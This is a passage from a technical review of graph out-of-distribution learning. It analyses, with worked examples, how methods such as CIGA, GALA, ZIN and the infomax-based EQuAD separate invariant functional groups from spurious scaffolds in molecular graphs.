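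The correct mask incurs a penalty only because this is a PIIF case, where S contains information about the label that C does not. In SPMotif, which Li and colleagues used for their synthetic tests, the motif determines the label, so the correct mask has no difference between clusters. Their optimality theorem also assumes that the invariant subgraph and the remainder are statistically independent, but a spurious correlation in the training data violates this assumption.

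These results are consistent with Yao and colleagues, who count MoleOOD and GIL among the methods that typically assume a weaker correlation between S and the label.

### Recombining estimated subgraphs

Another approach generates new environments. DIR (Wu and colleagues, who introduced it together with SPMotif) and GREA (Liu and colleagues, 2022) both split each training graph into an estimated invariant part and a remainder. They then join the invariant part of graph i to the remainder of graph j and keep the label of graph i, so n graphs yield n² combinations. If the split is correct, the new molecules have the right functional group on a random scaffold, which removes the spurious correlation.

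Chen and colleagues worked out what happens if the split is backwards, so that a new graph takes its scaffold and label from graph i and its functional group from graph j. They start from two environments with flip probabilities (α, β) of (0.25, 0.1) and (0.25, 0.2), which pool to (0.25, 0.15). Half of all the graphs contain each functional group, so the new graph gets either one with probability 0.5, whatever its label. The scaffold keeps its original label, so β stays at 0.15.

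| Data | α | β | Better predictor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled training data | 0.25 | 0.15 | S |
| Recombined, correct split | 0.25 | 0.50 | C |
| Recombined, backwards split | 0.50 | 0.15 | S |

In the last row, C carries no information about the label. The augmentation has destroyed the real signal and left the spurious one intact.

The split is also likely to be backwards here when S is the better predictor, because the model that produces the split trains on the same data and tends to select S as the invariant part. Recombination then confirms the mistake. DIR and GREA therefore need C to be the stronger predictor, or something else that leads the model to select C first.

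### Matching subgraphs within a class

CIGA, the method from the 2022 paper by Chen and colleagues, avoids explicit environments. Two active molecules from different environments may have different scaffolds, but they should share the functional group that makes them active. CIGA therefore looks for a subgraph that is as similar as possible across graphs with the same label. With Ĝ as the subgraph extracted from one graph and Ĝ′ as the one extracted from another graph of the same class, the problem is

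maximise I(Ĝ;Y), subject to Ĝ maximising I(Ĝ;Ĝ′|Y) among subgraphs up to a given size.

Taken literally, the constraint has no effect in the two-piece model. If the two graphs are drawn independently from the same class, neither gives any information about the other once the label is known, so I(Ĝ;Ĝ′|Y) is zero for every choice of subgraph. The practical version uses a contrastive loss, which pulls together the vectors of subgraphs from the same class and pushes apart those from different classes. This loss does favour a piece that recurs within a class.

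CIGA favours the piece that recurs most often among graphs of the same class. With α = 0.2, two random graphs of the same class share their invariant piece C with probability 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. They share their spurious piece S with probability 0.58 if β = 0.3, but 0.82 if β = 0.1. CIGA therefore extracts C in the first case and S in the second, which is why it assumes H(C|Y) < H(S|Y).

*Raising the Bar in Graph OOD Generalization* (Shen, 2025) also avoids explicit environments. It gives each class prototypes, which are typical representations of its members. One loss matches each graph to the correct prototypes, and another keeps the prototypes of different classes apart. The method is meant to address both the difficulty of modelling environments and the tendency of invariant subgraphs from different classes to look alike.

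### Why pooled data cannot identify the invariant feature

EIIL, LfF and DisC rely on a dominant S, while the other methods rely on a dominant C. A user can measure the strength of each piece in the pooled data, at least in simple cases, but can't choose a method from these measurements because they don't show which piece is C.

Chen and colleagues proved this in 2023 with the running example, whose environments (0.2, 0.1) and (0.2, 0.3) pool to the symmetric (0.2, 0.2). They compare it with a second world in which the pieces swap roles, so that the formerly spurious piece has a fixed flip probability of 0.2 and the formerly invariant piece has flip probabilities of 0.1 and 0.3. The pooled data are identical in the two worlds: both pieces match the label in 64% of graphs, only the first in 16%, only the second in 16% and neither in 4%. A learning algorithm given only these data must return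 the same predictor in both worlds, so it fails to isolate the invariant piece in at least one.

One might think that this depends on the tie between C and S. Lin, Tan and colleagues (2022), in *ZIN*, had already given an example without a tie. The table lists how often each feature matches the label in the two environments:

| Example | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Pooled | Invariant feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
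| Chen and colleagues, first world | 80%, 80% | 90%, 70% | 80%, 80% | 1 |
| Chen and colleagues, second world | 90%, 70% | 80%, 80% | 80%, 80% | 2 |
| Lin and colleagues, first world | 75%, 75% | 80%, 90% | 75%, 85% | 1 |
| Lin and colleagues, second world | 80%, 70% | 85%, 85% | 75%, 85% | 2 |

In both worlds of the second pair, feature 2 is clearly the stronger predictor, but it is spurious in one and invariant in the other.

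Lin and colleagues built both of these worlds from handwritten digits. The first is the usual Coloured MNIST, where the digit's shape is feature 1 and its colour is feature 2. In the second, which they call MCOLOR, colour is invariant and shape is spurious. In each test set, the spurious feature matches the label only 10% of the time.

| Method | Environment labels | Test accuracy, shape invariant | Test accuracy, colour invariant |
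|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | No | 14.5% | 80.1% |
| LfF | No | 21.2% | 74.2% |
| EIIL | No | 67.2% | 17.8% |
| IRM | Yes | 66.4% | 84.7% |

EIIL discarded colour in both worlds, although this was right in only one and made it fail badly in the other. LfF apparently kept relying on colour, even though it is designed to remove the stronger feature. Only IRM, which had the environment labels, did well in both worlds.

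The problem extends beyond two binary features. Lin and colleagues prove that for any data distribution of this kind, another process with a different set of invariant features generates the same distribution. Methods that succeed without environment labels must therefore rely on something beyond the pooled distribution, such as the order in which a network learns features or the size of the spurious subgraph.

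### Variation sufficiency and variation consistency

Chen and colleagues respond with two assumptions, which they present as the minimum for learning invariance on graphs:

- Variation sufficiency: for every spurious subgraph, there are two training environments in which its relation to the label differs, while the relation of the invariant subgraph to the label is the same.
- Variation consistency: H(C|Y) ≠ H(S|Y) in every training environment.

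The first is also a requirement of IRM. If a spurious subgraph's relation to the label never varies in training, a method cannot identify the subgraph as spurious even with environment labels.

The second assumption has to be stronger than its formula, which only requires the two entropies to differ in each environment. They do differ in both environments of the running example, which the assumption is meant to exclude. The surrounding explanation indicates that the same feature should be the stronger one in every environment. This excludes the running example, where S is stronger in the first environment and C in the second.

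Even this reading does not exclude the example of Lin and colleagues, although Chen and colleagues write that it does. In Lin's first world, S is stronger than C in both environments (80% and 90%, against 75%). In the second, C is stronger than S in both (85%, against 80% and 70%). Both worlds satisfy variation sufficiency and variation consistency, but their pooled data are identical, so the two assumptions are not enough to identify C. A learner would also need to know which feature is stronger, which Chen and colleagues set out to avoid requiring.

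Neither assumption is easy to check from data. Variation sufficiency concerns differences between environments, which pooling averages away. A pooled β of 0.2 might come from two environments at 0.1 and 0.3 or from two at 0.2. With environment labels, one could at least measure which features vary, but these methods would then be largely unnecessary.

Variation consistency is no easier to establish. A clear difference in pooled strength isn't enough, because the order of strength can still differ between environments. For example, environments with β = 0.05 and β = 0.25 pool to 0.15, so with α = 0.2, S is the stronger predictor in the pooled data and in the first environment but the weaker one in the second. Chen and colleagues instead argue from chemistry that, given how people collect such data, a functional group and a scaffold are unlikely to swap their order of strength between environments.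 This is plausible for some datasets, but a chemist has to judge it case by case.

### Using auxiliary information

Lin and colleagues propose to look for environments in information that accompanies the data, such as the time or place of collection. Their method, ZIN, takes an auxiliary variable Z for each example and learns a function ρ that assigns the example to one of K environments on the basis of Z alone. It then solves

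minimise over Φ and w, maximise over ρ and w₁, …, w_K: R(w ∘ Φ) + λ Σₖ [Rₖ(w ∘ Φ) − Rₖ(wₖ ∘ Φ)].

Rₖ is environment k's contribution to the risk, and wₖ is a classifier fitted only to that environment. The bracket measures how much Rₖ would fall if wₖ replaced the shared classifier, which is zero for every k if the shared classifier is optimal in every environment. ρ is trained to find the split that maximizes these reductions, and Φ is trained to eliminate them.

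In the running example, the uncertainty about the label given S alone is 0.72 bits in the pooled data and 0.68 bits on average within the two environments. If Z reveals the environment, a representation that keeps only S therefore has a penalty of about 0.05 bits, measured by cross-entropy, while one that keeps only C has no penalty.

Lin and colleagues prove that, under some technical assumptions and with a suitable λ, ZIN selects the invariant features if Z meets two conditions. First, no split based on Z improves the prediction of the label from C. Second, for every spurious feature, some split based on Z improves the prediction of the label from that feature. They also prove that ZIN can fail if either condition does not hold.

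Because of the first condition, ρ may not use the label or assign examples individually. Otherwise, it could put the examples where C predicts the label correctly in one environment and the rest in another, making C look as unstable as S. EIIL can do this because it assigns each example its own probabilities, and only the choice of reference model leads it towards separating examples by whether S predicts the label correctly instead.

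For molecules, the year of measurement might serve as Z if chemists worked on different scaffolds in different years but measured activity the same way. Using the assay's identity as Z would be riskier, because some assays may record a weak effect as active while others do not. The assay would then directly affect the recorded label, and the relation between C and that label would differ between assays.

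In Lin and colleagues' experiments, ZIN's accuracy depended heavily on the choice of Z. To classify land cover from satellite data, they trained models on locations outside Africa and tested them on Africa. ERM reached 58.3%, ZIN with climate variables 62.5%, and ZIN with latitude and longitude 66.1%. They say the climate variables did worse than latitude and longitude because climate itself helps predict land cover, which violates the first condition. On CelebA, where the task was to recognise a smile and gender was the spurious feature, ZIN's worst test accuracy rose from 47.6% with one auxiliary annotation to 67.3% with seven. IRM, which used the gender labels, reached 75.0%.

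Chen and colleagues object that suitable auxiliary information for graphs is often unavailable or expensive, and that nobody can verify the conditions on Z without further assumptions. The second objection applies equally to variation consistency. But a chemist can reason about how the year of measurement might affect an assay, which seems easier than comparing the strengths of two features before anyone has identified either.

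### GALA: matching across the split

Graph invAriant Learning Assistant (GALA), the method that Chen and colleagues built on their two assumptions, combines the biased model of EIIL and LfF with the matching of CIGA:

1. Train an assistant model that is prone to rely on spurious features. An ordinary ERM model is the default choice.
2. Split the training graphs by whether the assistant predicts their label correctly.
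3. Train a subgraph extractor with a contrastive loss across the split. Pull together the subgraphs of two graphs that have the same label but different assistant predictions. Push apart those of two graphs that have different labels but the same assistant prediction.
4. Train a classifier on the extracted subgraphs at the same time.

With α = 0.2 and β = 0.1, an ERM assistant predicts the label from S, so S equals the label in every graph the assistant gets right and has the opposite sign in every graph it gets wrong. Two graphs with the same label, one from each group, therefore never share their S piece, but they share their C piece 68% of the time. Matching graphs across the two groups selects C, whereas CIGA would have selected S. The pairs that GALA pushes apart also help, because they have the same S piece but different labels.

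Chen and colleagues argue that when C is the stronger predictor, the assistant model learns both features. Invariant correlations then dominate among the graphs it classifies correctly, and spurious ones among the graphs it misclassifies. They add that the information shared across the split cannot exceed what CIGA measures over the whole training set, and that the true invariant subgraph reaches this limit. Since mutual information is symmetric, it should not matter which side of the split S dominates.

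The argument requires C to have much the same relation to the label on both sides. An assistant that follows C breaks this requirement. The best predictor at β = 0.3 does follow C, and then the calculation comes out backwards:

| Pooled β | Assistant follows | Same-label pairs across the split that share C | Same-label pairs across the split that share S |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | S | 68% | 0% |
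| 0.3 | C | 0% | 58% |
| 0.3 | S | 68% | 0% |

In the second row, GALA selects the scaffold. GALA requires the assistant in the third row, which relies on S even though C predicts the label better. Simplicity bias may produce such an assistant, since networks can rely on a simpler feature even when it is less predictive, but it does not guarantee one.

The theorem does not remove this dependence, because it assumes that the split already separates the spurious correlations in a suitable way. Its proof shows only that the invariant subgraph is one of the maximisers, so there may be others. The proof also assumes that S has a higher conditional entropy than C on one side of the split. This fails in the first row of the table, where S has zero conditional entropy on both sides because entropy does not depend on the direction of a correlation. GALA still works there because the contrastive loss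 compares the pieces themselves.

Chen and colleagues measured the strength of C on both sides of the split in their synthetic data and report that it stayed stable whether C or S was stronger. This suggests that their assistants relied on S in both regimes. On a two-piece dataset where S was stronger, adding CIGA's penalty made the assistant overfit to S and improved the split. Sorting graphs by clusters in the assistant's internal representation often worked better than sorting them by its predictions, but predictions worked better on the drug data. If the assistant makes very few mistakes, GALA repeats the smaller group of graphs to keep the contrastive loss from collapsing.

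All these choices require evidence about which assistant is biased in the right way. In the two-piece experiments, this evidence came from the validation sets, where Chen and colleagues made the spurious correlation 0.2 weaker than in training, down to a minimum of one third. A setting that relies on S loses accuracy on such data, so selecting settings by validation accuracy favours those that rely on C. In their graph version of Coloured MNIST, the validation data have the same reversed colours as the test data. Someone with only pooled training data has no such evidence, and would train the same assistant, obtain the same split and extract the same subgraph in both of Lin's worlds.

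To be reliable, the method therefore needs a source of bias towards S that doesn't depend on how strongly S predicts the label. Yao and colleagues try to get this bias from an infomax objective, which trains the biased model without labels and exploits the larger size of the spurious subgraph.

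## How an infomax objective comes to learn spurious features

The infomax principle, which Ralph Linsker proposed in 1988, is to learn a representation without labels by choosing the function g that maximises I(X; g(X)), the mutual information between an input X and its representation. Without some constraint on g, copying the whole input would be a perfect solution. Linsker already discussed constraints, as Tschannen, Djolonga and colleagues (2019) note in *On Mutual Information Maximization for Representation Learning*. In 1995, Anthony Bell and Terrence Sejnowski applied infomax to blind source separation, the problem of recovering individual signals, such as voices, from recordings that mix them. Mutual information can be infinite for continuous signals, so they maximised the entropy of the output instead. *Evolution Is All You Need* (2020) traces the use of infomax for representation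 learning back to their work.

Later methods mostly compare two views of one input, such as the top and bottom halves of an image. They encode each view separately and maximise the mutual information between the two codes, I(g₁(X₁); g₂(X₂)). By the data processing inequality, this is a lower bound on I(X; g₁(X₁), g₂(X₂)), the quantity in Linsker's principle. It is also easier to estimate, since the codes are much shorter than the input. But encoding a detail of the input now helps only if both views contain evidence of it, whereas under Linsker's principle every detail adds information.

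Hjelm, Fedorov and colleagues (2018) introduced Deep InfoMax in *Learning deep representations by mutual information estimation and maximization*. The method compares a vector for the whole image with vectors for small patches of it. They found that building locality into the objective can make the features much more useful for later tasks. A whole-image vector that shares information with every patch has to contain information present in many of them. Veličković, Fedus and colleagues (2018), who adapted the method to graphs in *Deep Graph Infomax*, gave the class label as an example of such information. For a molecule whose activity depends on five of its twenty atoms, the scaffold is a better example than the activity label.

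### Training without labels

Deep Graph Infomax trains a graph neural network as follows:

1. The network computes a vector h(v) for every node v of a graph G.
2. The readout averages these vectors and applies a sigmoid function, which squeezes every entry into the range from 0 to 1. The result is the graph vector h(G).
3. A corruption step supplies negative examples, which are node vectors that don't belong with h(G). With many graphs, these can come from another graph in the training set. With one large graph, the usual method is to keep the edges, shuffle the features among the nodes and run the network again.
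4. A discriminator D estimates the probability that a node vector and a graph vector belong together. It has the form D(h(v), h(G)) = σ(h(v)ᵀ W h(G)), where W is a learned matrix and σ the sigmoid.
5. Gradient steps adjust the network and W together to increase

L = 1/(N + M) · [ Σ log D(h(v), h(G)) + Σ log(1 − D(h̃(u), h(G))) ],

where the sums run over N real nodes v and M corrupted nodes u, whose vectors are h̃(u).

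L stands in for mutual information because the discriminator can only succeed if node vectors contain information about their graph. Suppose there are as many corrupted nodes as real ones. If node and graph vectors are independent, the best discriminator always outputs 0.5, and L is −0.69. If they share one fair bit, real pairs always match and corrupted pairs match half the time. The best discriminator outputs 2/3 for a match and 0 for a mismatch, and L rises to −0.48. With two shared bits, L rises to −0.31. L therefore grows with the shared information, but it can never exceed zero and doesn't measure the information in bits. It tracks the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a bounded measure of how much two distributions differ. Veličković and colleagues also prove a link to mutual information itself, but they assume that the readout gives each graph a different vector, and averaging doesn't guarantee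 this.

They tested the features on node classification, mostly in single large graphs. On the citation network Cora, a linear classifier on the learned node vectors reached 82.3% accuracy, compared with 81.5% for a similar network trained with labels and 69.3% for an untrained network. Cora suits the method because papers mostly cite others on the same topic, so information widespread in a neighbourhood also tends to predict the label. InfoGraph, a 2019 method by Sun and colleagues, applies the idea to whole graphs. According to *On the Adversarial Robustness of Graph Contrastive Learning Methods* (2023), it maximises the mutual information between a graph's vector and those of substructures of different sizes, such as nodes, edges and triangles.

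### Why the larger part has the advantage

Yao and colleagues observed that the label does not appear in this objective, so how strongly S predicts the label cannot determine what the network learns. What it learns depends instead on how many nodes contain information about each feature.

The two-piece model shows this with a few sums. Let the functional group C have 5 nodes and the scaffold S have 15. Suppose that each node vector reveals the value of its own piece, and that the graph vector has room for just one bit. With α = 0.2 and β = 0.1, C and S agree in 74% of the graphs, so knowing one gives 0.17 bits about the other. The table adds up the information that all 20 nodes share with the graph vector:

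| β | Information between C and S | Total if the graph vector holds S | Total if it holds C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.17 bits | 15.9 bits | 7.6 bits |
| 0.3 | 0.04 bits | 15.2 bits | 5.6 bits |

S has the higher total in both rows, although an ERM model would rely on S in the first and C in the second. GALA needs its assistant model to have this kind of bias toward S, but cannot guarantee it.

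Removing the labels leaves some of the correlation in place, because features that both correlate with the label also correlate with each other. The gap between the two totals is 10 × (1 − I(C;S)), so a stronger correlation narrows it but never changes its sign. In this simple model, which feature has the larger total depends only on the sizes of the two pieces.

Using a single summary for the whole graph is part of the reason an infomax objective can miss a feature that occurs in only one place. *Graph InfoClust* (2020) adds summaries of smaller clusters of nodes, so it should be more likely to learn such a feature.

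### The theorem

Yao and colleagues turn this observation into a guarantee, their Theorem 4.1. Write |G_c| and |G_s| for the numbers of nodes in the invariant and spurious subgraphs. The theorem assumes that:

- C and S have the same entropy, H(C) = H(S) = δ_f.
- Every node is more informative about its own part than about the other, by at least δ_l and at most δ_r bits. For nodes in the invariant subgraph, δ_l ≤ I(h(v); C) − I(h(v); S) ≤ δ_r. For nodes in the spurious subgraph, the same holds with C and S exchanged.
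- The graph vector can encode k independent features, each with an entropy of at most δ_f.
- The spurious subgraph is large enough: |G_s|/|G_c| > δ_r/δ_l.

The conclusion is that the graph vector which maximises the average of I(h(v); h(G)), taken over all nodes and graphs, contains only spurious features.

If δ_r is 0.6 bits and δ_l is 0.3 bits, the threshold is 0.6/0.3 = 2. A 15-node base with a 5-node motif has a ratio of 3, which is above the threshold, while an 8-node base with the same motif has a ratio of 1.6, which is below it.

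The proof assumes that some entry of the best graph vector encodes C, and then switches that entry to S. Each base node gains at least δ_l bits from the switch, and each motif node loses at most δ_r, so the total change is at least |G_s|δ_l − |G_c|δ_r. For the 15-node base this bound is 4.5 − 3.0 = 1.5 bits, so the original vector cannot have been the best. For the 8-node base the bound is 2.4 − 3.0 = −0.6 bits, so the argument does not apply. The network could still learn S there, because the bound combines the worst case for the base with the worst case for the motif. If every node had the same preference for its own part, the bound would be positive for any base larger than the motif.

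A threshold based on the worst node can also be very hard to meet. After a few rounds of message passing, the representation of an atom next to the join contains information from both pieces. If even one atom is equally informative about C and S, δ_l is zero and no base is large enough.

### Counting the same information twice

The more serious problem is that the proof calculates the information in the graph vector by adding up the information in its entries. This is valid if the entries are independent, both overall and given the node vector, but not if they contain overlapping information.

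Suppose that C and S are unrelated in the data, that each of the 15 base nodes has 0.3 bits about S and none about C, and that each of the 5 motif nodes has 0.6 bits about C and none about S. These numbers meet the theorem's conditions on the nodes. The totals for different graph vectors are:

| Content of the graph vector | Sum used in the proof | Actual mutual information |
|---|---|---|
| C | 3.0 bits | 3.0 bits |
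| S | 4.5 bits | 4.5 bits |
| C and S | 7.5 bits | 7.5 bits |
| S twice | 9.0 bits | 4.5 bits |

The change from the third row to the fourth is the switch in the proof. The sum rises by 1.5 bits, as it must by the theorem, but the actual mutual information falls by 3 bits because the second copy of S adds no information and the information about C is lost.

The four-way decomposition that Halder and colleagues apply to the label shows where the error arises. The information that two features give about a third variable consists of a part unique to each feature, a redundant part found in both, and a synergistic part available only from the two together. The joint information counts the redundant part once, but a sum over features counts it twice, and when both features are copies of S, all of the information is redundant.

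The theorem assumes that entries are independent and that each has an entropy of at most H(S), which rules out the copies. An entry that encodes all of S has an entropy of at least H(S), so its entropy must be exactly H(S). Two such entries determine each other completely and cannot be independent, unless S has no entropy. Yao and colleagues say their description of the graph vector is motivated by evidence that neural networks tend to encode features repeatedly. That may well be true of trained networks, but repetition does not increase mutual information, so it cannot explain why the objective would favour a vector that encodes only S.

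The theorem's conclusion thus fails once the graph vector can encode both features. Adding C to a vector that already encodes S never lowers I(h(v); h(G)), and raises the total whenever some node has information about C that S does not provide.

A weaker claim still holds. If the vector has room for only one of the two features, the objective selects S under the stated condition, as the first two rows of the table show. More generally, when there are more independent features than the vector can hold, the objective should favor those that many nodes share. It then favors S, but it excludes C only if S and other widespread features fill the vector.

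In SPMotif, the identities of the motif and the base take at most 3.2 bits together, so the encoders that Yao and colleagues trained, which had 32 or 64 hidden dimensions, seem to have had room for both. A network might still fill these dimensions with other details of the base, such as its size, or fail to find the best solution. It would take experiments to find out whether this happens.

Even without the double counting, the proof would not match the network. The proof changes the graph vector while keeping the information in the node vectors fixed. In Deep Graph Infomax, the graph vector is an average of the node vectors, so training cannot change the graph vector without also changing the node vectors.

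### An assumption about size instead of strength

The result that pooled data cannot identify the invariant feature also applies to the infomax approach. If the two features in the paired worlds of Lin and colleagues were pieces of a graph, infomax would favour the larger piece in both worlds and be right only in the world where that piece is spurious. The approach therefore relies on an assumption about size instead of one about correlation strength.

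This is probably a good trade for molecules, because a chemist often knows that a small functional group is responsible for an effect without knowing how strongly the scaffold correlates with activity in a particular dataset. The sizes of the pieces also don't have to change when the correlation does. But the ratio δ_r/δ_l depends on the trained encoder and can't be calculated without knowing C and S, so a user can judge whether the spurious part is larger but not whether the difference is large enough.

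The assumption fails when a property depends on most of the molecule. Yao, Chen and colleagues (2025) acknowledge in *Learning Graph Invariance by Harnessing Spuriosity* that ordinary infomax learns more invariant content as the invariant subgraph grows, and they propose a biased version to suppress that content.

### What the training procedure contributes

Even a correct theorem about mutual information might not predict what a network learns. Tschannen and colleagues trained encoders on the top halves of handwritten digits, using the bottom halves as the second view, and then measured how well a linear classifier could recognise the digit from the code for the top half. Raw pixels gave about 85%. Several results are hard to explain if mutual information is what makes the features good:

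- An invertible encoder loses no information, so the true mutual information is at its maximum whatever the weights are. Training such an encoder still improved the classifier. By training against the classifier instead, they also produced an invertible encoder whose code was worse than raw pixels.
- More powerful discriminators allow tighter estimates of mutual information, but a simple bilinear one led to better features.
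- When they trained two types of encoder to reach the same estimated mutual information, the convolutional network gave clearly better features than the fully connected one. With labels, both types reached about 94%.

Tschannen and colleagues conclude that the success of these methods is only loosely connected to mutual information and depends heavily on the encoder and the discriminator. The choice of negatives also matters. If the negatives are not drawn independently, the common estimator InfoNCE can exceed the true mutual information. The researchers suggest that the methods work more like metric learning, which trains a network to place related examples close together and unrelated ones far apart.

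*Rethinking and Scaling Up Graph Contrastive Learning* (Zheng, Pan and colleagues, 2022) finds an even looser connection between Deep Graph Infomax and mutual information. In the published code, the sigmoid in the readout makes all entries of the graph vector nearly equal, at about 0.5 on Cora with the usual activation functions. A constant vector has no mutual information with anything. Replacing the graph vector with a vector of ones and simplifying the discriminator gave 82.5% accuracy on Cora, compared with 81.7% for the original in the paper's tests. The network was learning to distinguish nodes with their own features from nodes with shuffled features.

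Zheng and colleagues report the same defect in MVGRL, a related method that compares nodes and summaries across two versions of a graph, and which Yao and colleagues used as their infomax encoder. The finding may not carry over to the spurious-feature experiments, which used many graphs and a different software library, because Zheng and colleagues demonstrated it on single graphs. When the negatives come from other graphs, a constant graph vector would leave the discriminator no better than chance, so training can succeed only if the vector varies. When the negatives are made by shuffling features, the larger part of the graph could have an advantage for a different reason. In a graph with a 15-node base and a 5-node motif, three quarters of the real nodes belong to the base, so most of the training signal comes from there.

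MVGRL also makes its second version of each graph by diffusion, which adds edges between nearby nodes. According to Yao and colleagues, this damages the invariant substructure and so encourages the network to learn spurious patterns. If they are right, some of the effect in their experiments comes from the diffusion rather than the size of the base.

### The SPMotif probe

To find out what the features contain, Yao and colleagues adapted the last-layer retraining of Kirichenko and colleagues. They trained one encoder with ERM and another with infomax, on SPMotif at b = 0.6 and b = 0.9, and froze both. They then trained a small two-layer classifier on each encoder's features, using half of the validation set, where the base does not predict the label. With the infomax features, test accuracy was below 40% on both datasets, where chance is 33%. The ERM features did much better, about as well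 as many methods designed for invariance.

This is good evidence that the infomax features contained little about the motif that the classifier could use. It is weaker evidence that they contained the base, because features that captured nothing useful would also give accuracy close to chance. Yao and colleagues also mention relatively high training accuracy, but a classifier can achieve that by memorising its examples. Training a classifier to predict the base from the same features would be a more direct test. An untrained encoder would also have been a useful comparison, because untrained networks did fairly well on Cora.

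The probe could also underestimate the invariant content. *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* (2023) reproduced the retraining method and found that it improves worst-group accuracy but does not eliminate all spurious correlations. A poor score might therefore arise partly because the classifier still relies on the base.

To test the role of size, Yao and colleagues ran a second experiment in which they reduced the average base from 40 nodes to 12 and attached ten motifs instead of one. Validation accuracy after retraining rose above 90%, and test accuracy was 62.1%, up from 40.3% with the large base. These results fit the size argument, but ten copies of a motif are also easier to detect than one, whatever the objective, and the infomax features still did worse than those from ERM. A cleaner test would vary only the size of the base and look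 for a change near some threshold.

The evidence from real molecules is less direct. On six drug datasets, Yao and colleagues trained classifiers on infomax features and compared their scores on training and validation data. Most showed a large gap, which they interpret as a sign of spurious features. But they selected the five classifiers with the lowest validation scores for each dataset, which tends to widen the gap. Ordinary overfitting would also produce a gap. In one dataset, which groups molecules by scaffold, the gap was smaller because the training score was lower, and Yao and colleagues accept that the features there may not be mainly spurious.

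They also replaced infomax with GraphCL, which trains a network to give similar vectors to two randomly altered copies of a graph. The table shows the accuracy of the final classifier, after a later stage had used the learned features to remove spurious information:

| Training data | ERM | With GraphCL features | With infomax features |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPMotif, b = 0.4 | 62.2% | 72.8% | 73.1% |
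| SPMotif, b = 0.6 | 55.2% | 70.7% | 71.9% |
| SPMotif, b = 0.9 | 49.4% | 67.8% | 69.5% |

On SPMotif, the infomax features beat GraphCL's each time, but by less than two points, while both improved on ERM by more than ten. On three drug datasets, infomax's lead was larger, between 1.9 and 3.7 points. So infomax may be a somewhat better choice, but much of the benefit on SPMotif does not require it. Yao and colleagues attribute GraphCL's lower scores to its random deletion of nodes or edges. Most deletions fall in the larger, spurious part of the graph, so a network that learns to ignore deletions learns to rely more on the smaller part.

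### Self-supervised models of images

Work on images has reached the opposite conclusion about random alterations. In *Views Can Be Deceiving*, Hamidieh, Zhang and colleagues (2024) studied SimSiam and SimCLR, two self-supervised methods, which learn without labels from a task built from the data itself. Both train a network to give similar vectors to two altered copies of a photograph. If an alteration destroys the details that distinguish a waterbird from a landbird but leaves the water recognisable, the network learns to group photographs by background.

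They tested this by training classifiers to tell two groups of images apart and measuring the error on altered images. In the table, "class confused" is the error for groups with different classes but the same spurious feature, and "spurious feature confused" is the error for groups with the same class but different spurious features. The remaining columns show SimSiam's worst-group accuracy and the percentage-point change when they made all groups equally common in training, either by dropping images from large groups or by repeating images from small ones. For every accuracy figure, they fitted the final linear classifier on balanced data.

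| Dataset | Class confused | Spurious feature confused | Worst group | Change, dropping | Change, repeating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 10.4% | 3.7% | 77.5% | +0.3 | +4.1 |
| Coloured MNIST | 31.6% | 8.3% | 75.4% | −10.6 | −5.3 |
| MetaShift | 16.3% | 13.6% | 42.3% | +3.9 | +2.7 |
| Spurious CIFAR-10 | not reported | not reported | 43.4% | −14.4 | −19.4 |
| Waterbirds | 25.3% | 11.2% | 48.3% | +0.5 | −0.3 |

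On all four datasets measured, the alterations obscured the class more often than they obscured the spurious feature. Making the groups equal in size removes the correlation between class and spurious feature, but this did not reliably help and sometimes did considerable harm. The result supports the claim that correlation strength is not the main factor determining which features a self-supervised network learns. The test is imperfect because equalizing the groups requires either dropping images, which leaves less data, or repeating them, which adds no variety.

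The image results do not support the stronger claim that such networks learn only spurious features. Hamidieh and colleagues prove that, in a simplified model with four equally common groups, a contrastive objective recovers both the invariant and the spurious feature, and the alterations affect how prominent each one is. The real networks also contained useful information about the class, at least on CelebA and Coloured MNIST, where predictions for the worst group were right about three quarters of the time.

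A modest change in training can make the class more prominent. Hamidieh and colleagues encoded one of the two copies with a version of the network that had the smaller weights in its later layers set to zero. With this change, SimSiam's worst-group accuracy rose from 42.3% to 79.6% on MetaShift and from 48.3% to 56.3% on Waterbirds.

A 2021 study of contrastive losses offers the closest parallel to the size argument. Hamidieh and colleagues cite it for the finding that large objects in an image can suppress the learning of small ones. Models trained without self-supervision can also have difficulty with small objects and misleading backgrounds. *Corner Cases* (2025) tested image models on objects of different sizes and positions, with different backgrounds. A masked autoencoder, which learns without labels by filling in hidden parts of images, showed a similar pattern to the other models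 but did worse than all of them on one group of images. Standard alterations of the training images improved a supervised network's accuracy on three of the four groups but reduced it on the fourth at every object size.

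## From spurious features to invariant ones: the EQuAD method

Features that describe a molecule's scaffold are a poor basis for predicting its activity, but they can be used to train a second network to ignore the scaffold. Yao and colleagues based EQuAD on this idea and named it after its three steps of encoding, quantifying and decorrelation. It starts from infomax features, which according to their Theorem 4.1 contain only the spurious features, S.

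### The three steps

1. Encoding takes the training graphs without their labels and returns a vector for each graph. A single infomax run may capture only part of S, so Yao and colleagues train networks with 2, 3 or 5 layers and 32 or 64 hidden dimensions, and save the vectors after 50, 100 and 150 passes through the data. This gives 18 sets of vectors per dataset.
2. Quantifying takes a set of vectors and the labels, and returns a score for every graph and class. A linear support vector machine, a classifier that separates classes with flat boundaries, learns to predict the label from the vectors, and a calibration step turns its outputs into probabilities. If the vectors contain only S, the probability for a graph's own label shows how closely the graph follows the spurious pattern.
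3. Decorrelation takes the graphs, the labels and the scores, and returns the final model. A new graph neural network trains from scratch on the labels, with a penalty that uses the scores as targets.

In the two-piece model with β = 0.1, a calibrated classifier that sees only S gives the correct label a probability of 0.9 in the 90% of graphs where S matches it, and 0.1 in the rest. With β = 0.3, the two scores are 0.7 and 0.3. The second step therefore measures the correlation strength that CIGA and DisC have to make assumptions about, and it works the same way whether C or S is the better predictor. A linear classifier suits this step because it has little capacity to memorise exceptions, which would then get high scores and look like graphs where S matches the label.

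Encoding takes about 65% of the running time, but a user only has to do it once to try different settings for the third step.

### Soft targets

Let sᵢⱼ be the score of graph i for class j, and ŝᵢⱼ the new network's output. The basic penalty is

−(1/N) Σᵢ Σⱼ sᵢⱼ log ŝᵢⱼ.

This is the usual cross-entropy loss with soft targets, which spread the probability over several classes instead of putting it all on one.

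Yao and colleagues explain the penalty with a small example. Half the graphs in one class follow the spurious pattern and have targets (0.9, 0.1), while the other half have targets (0.1, 0.9). They say that an output of (0.5, 0.5) minimises the penalty, whatever number replaces 0.9. A network that gives this output for every graph in the class treats the two halves alike, so they conclude that its representation carries no information about S.

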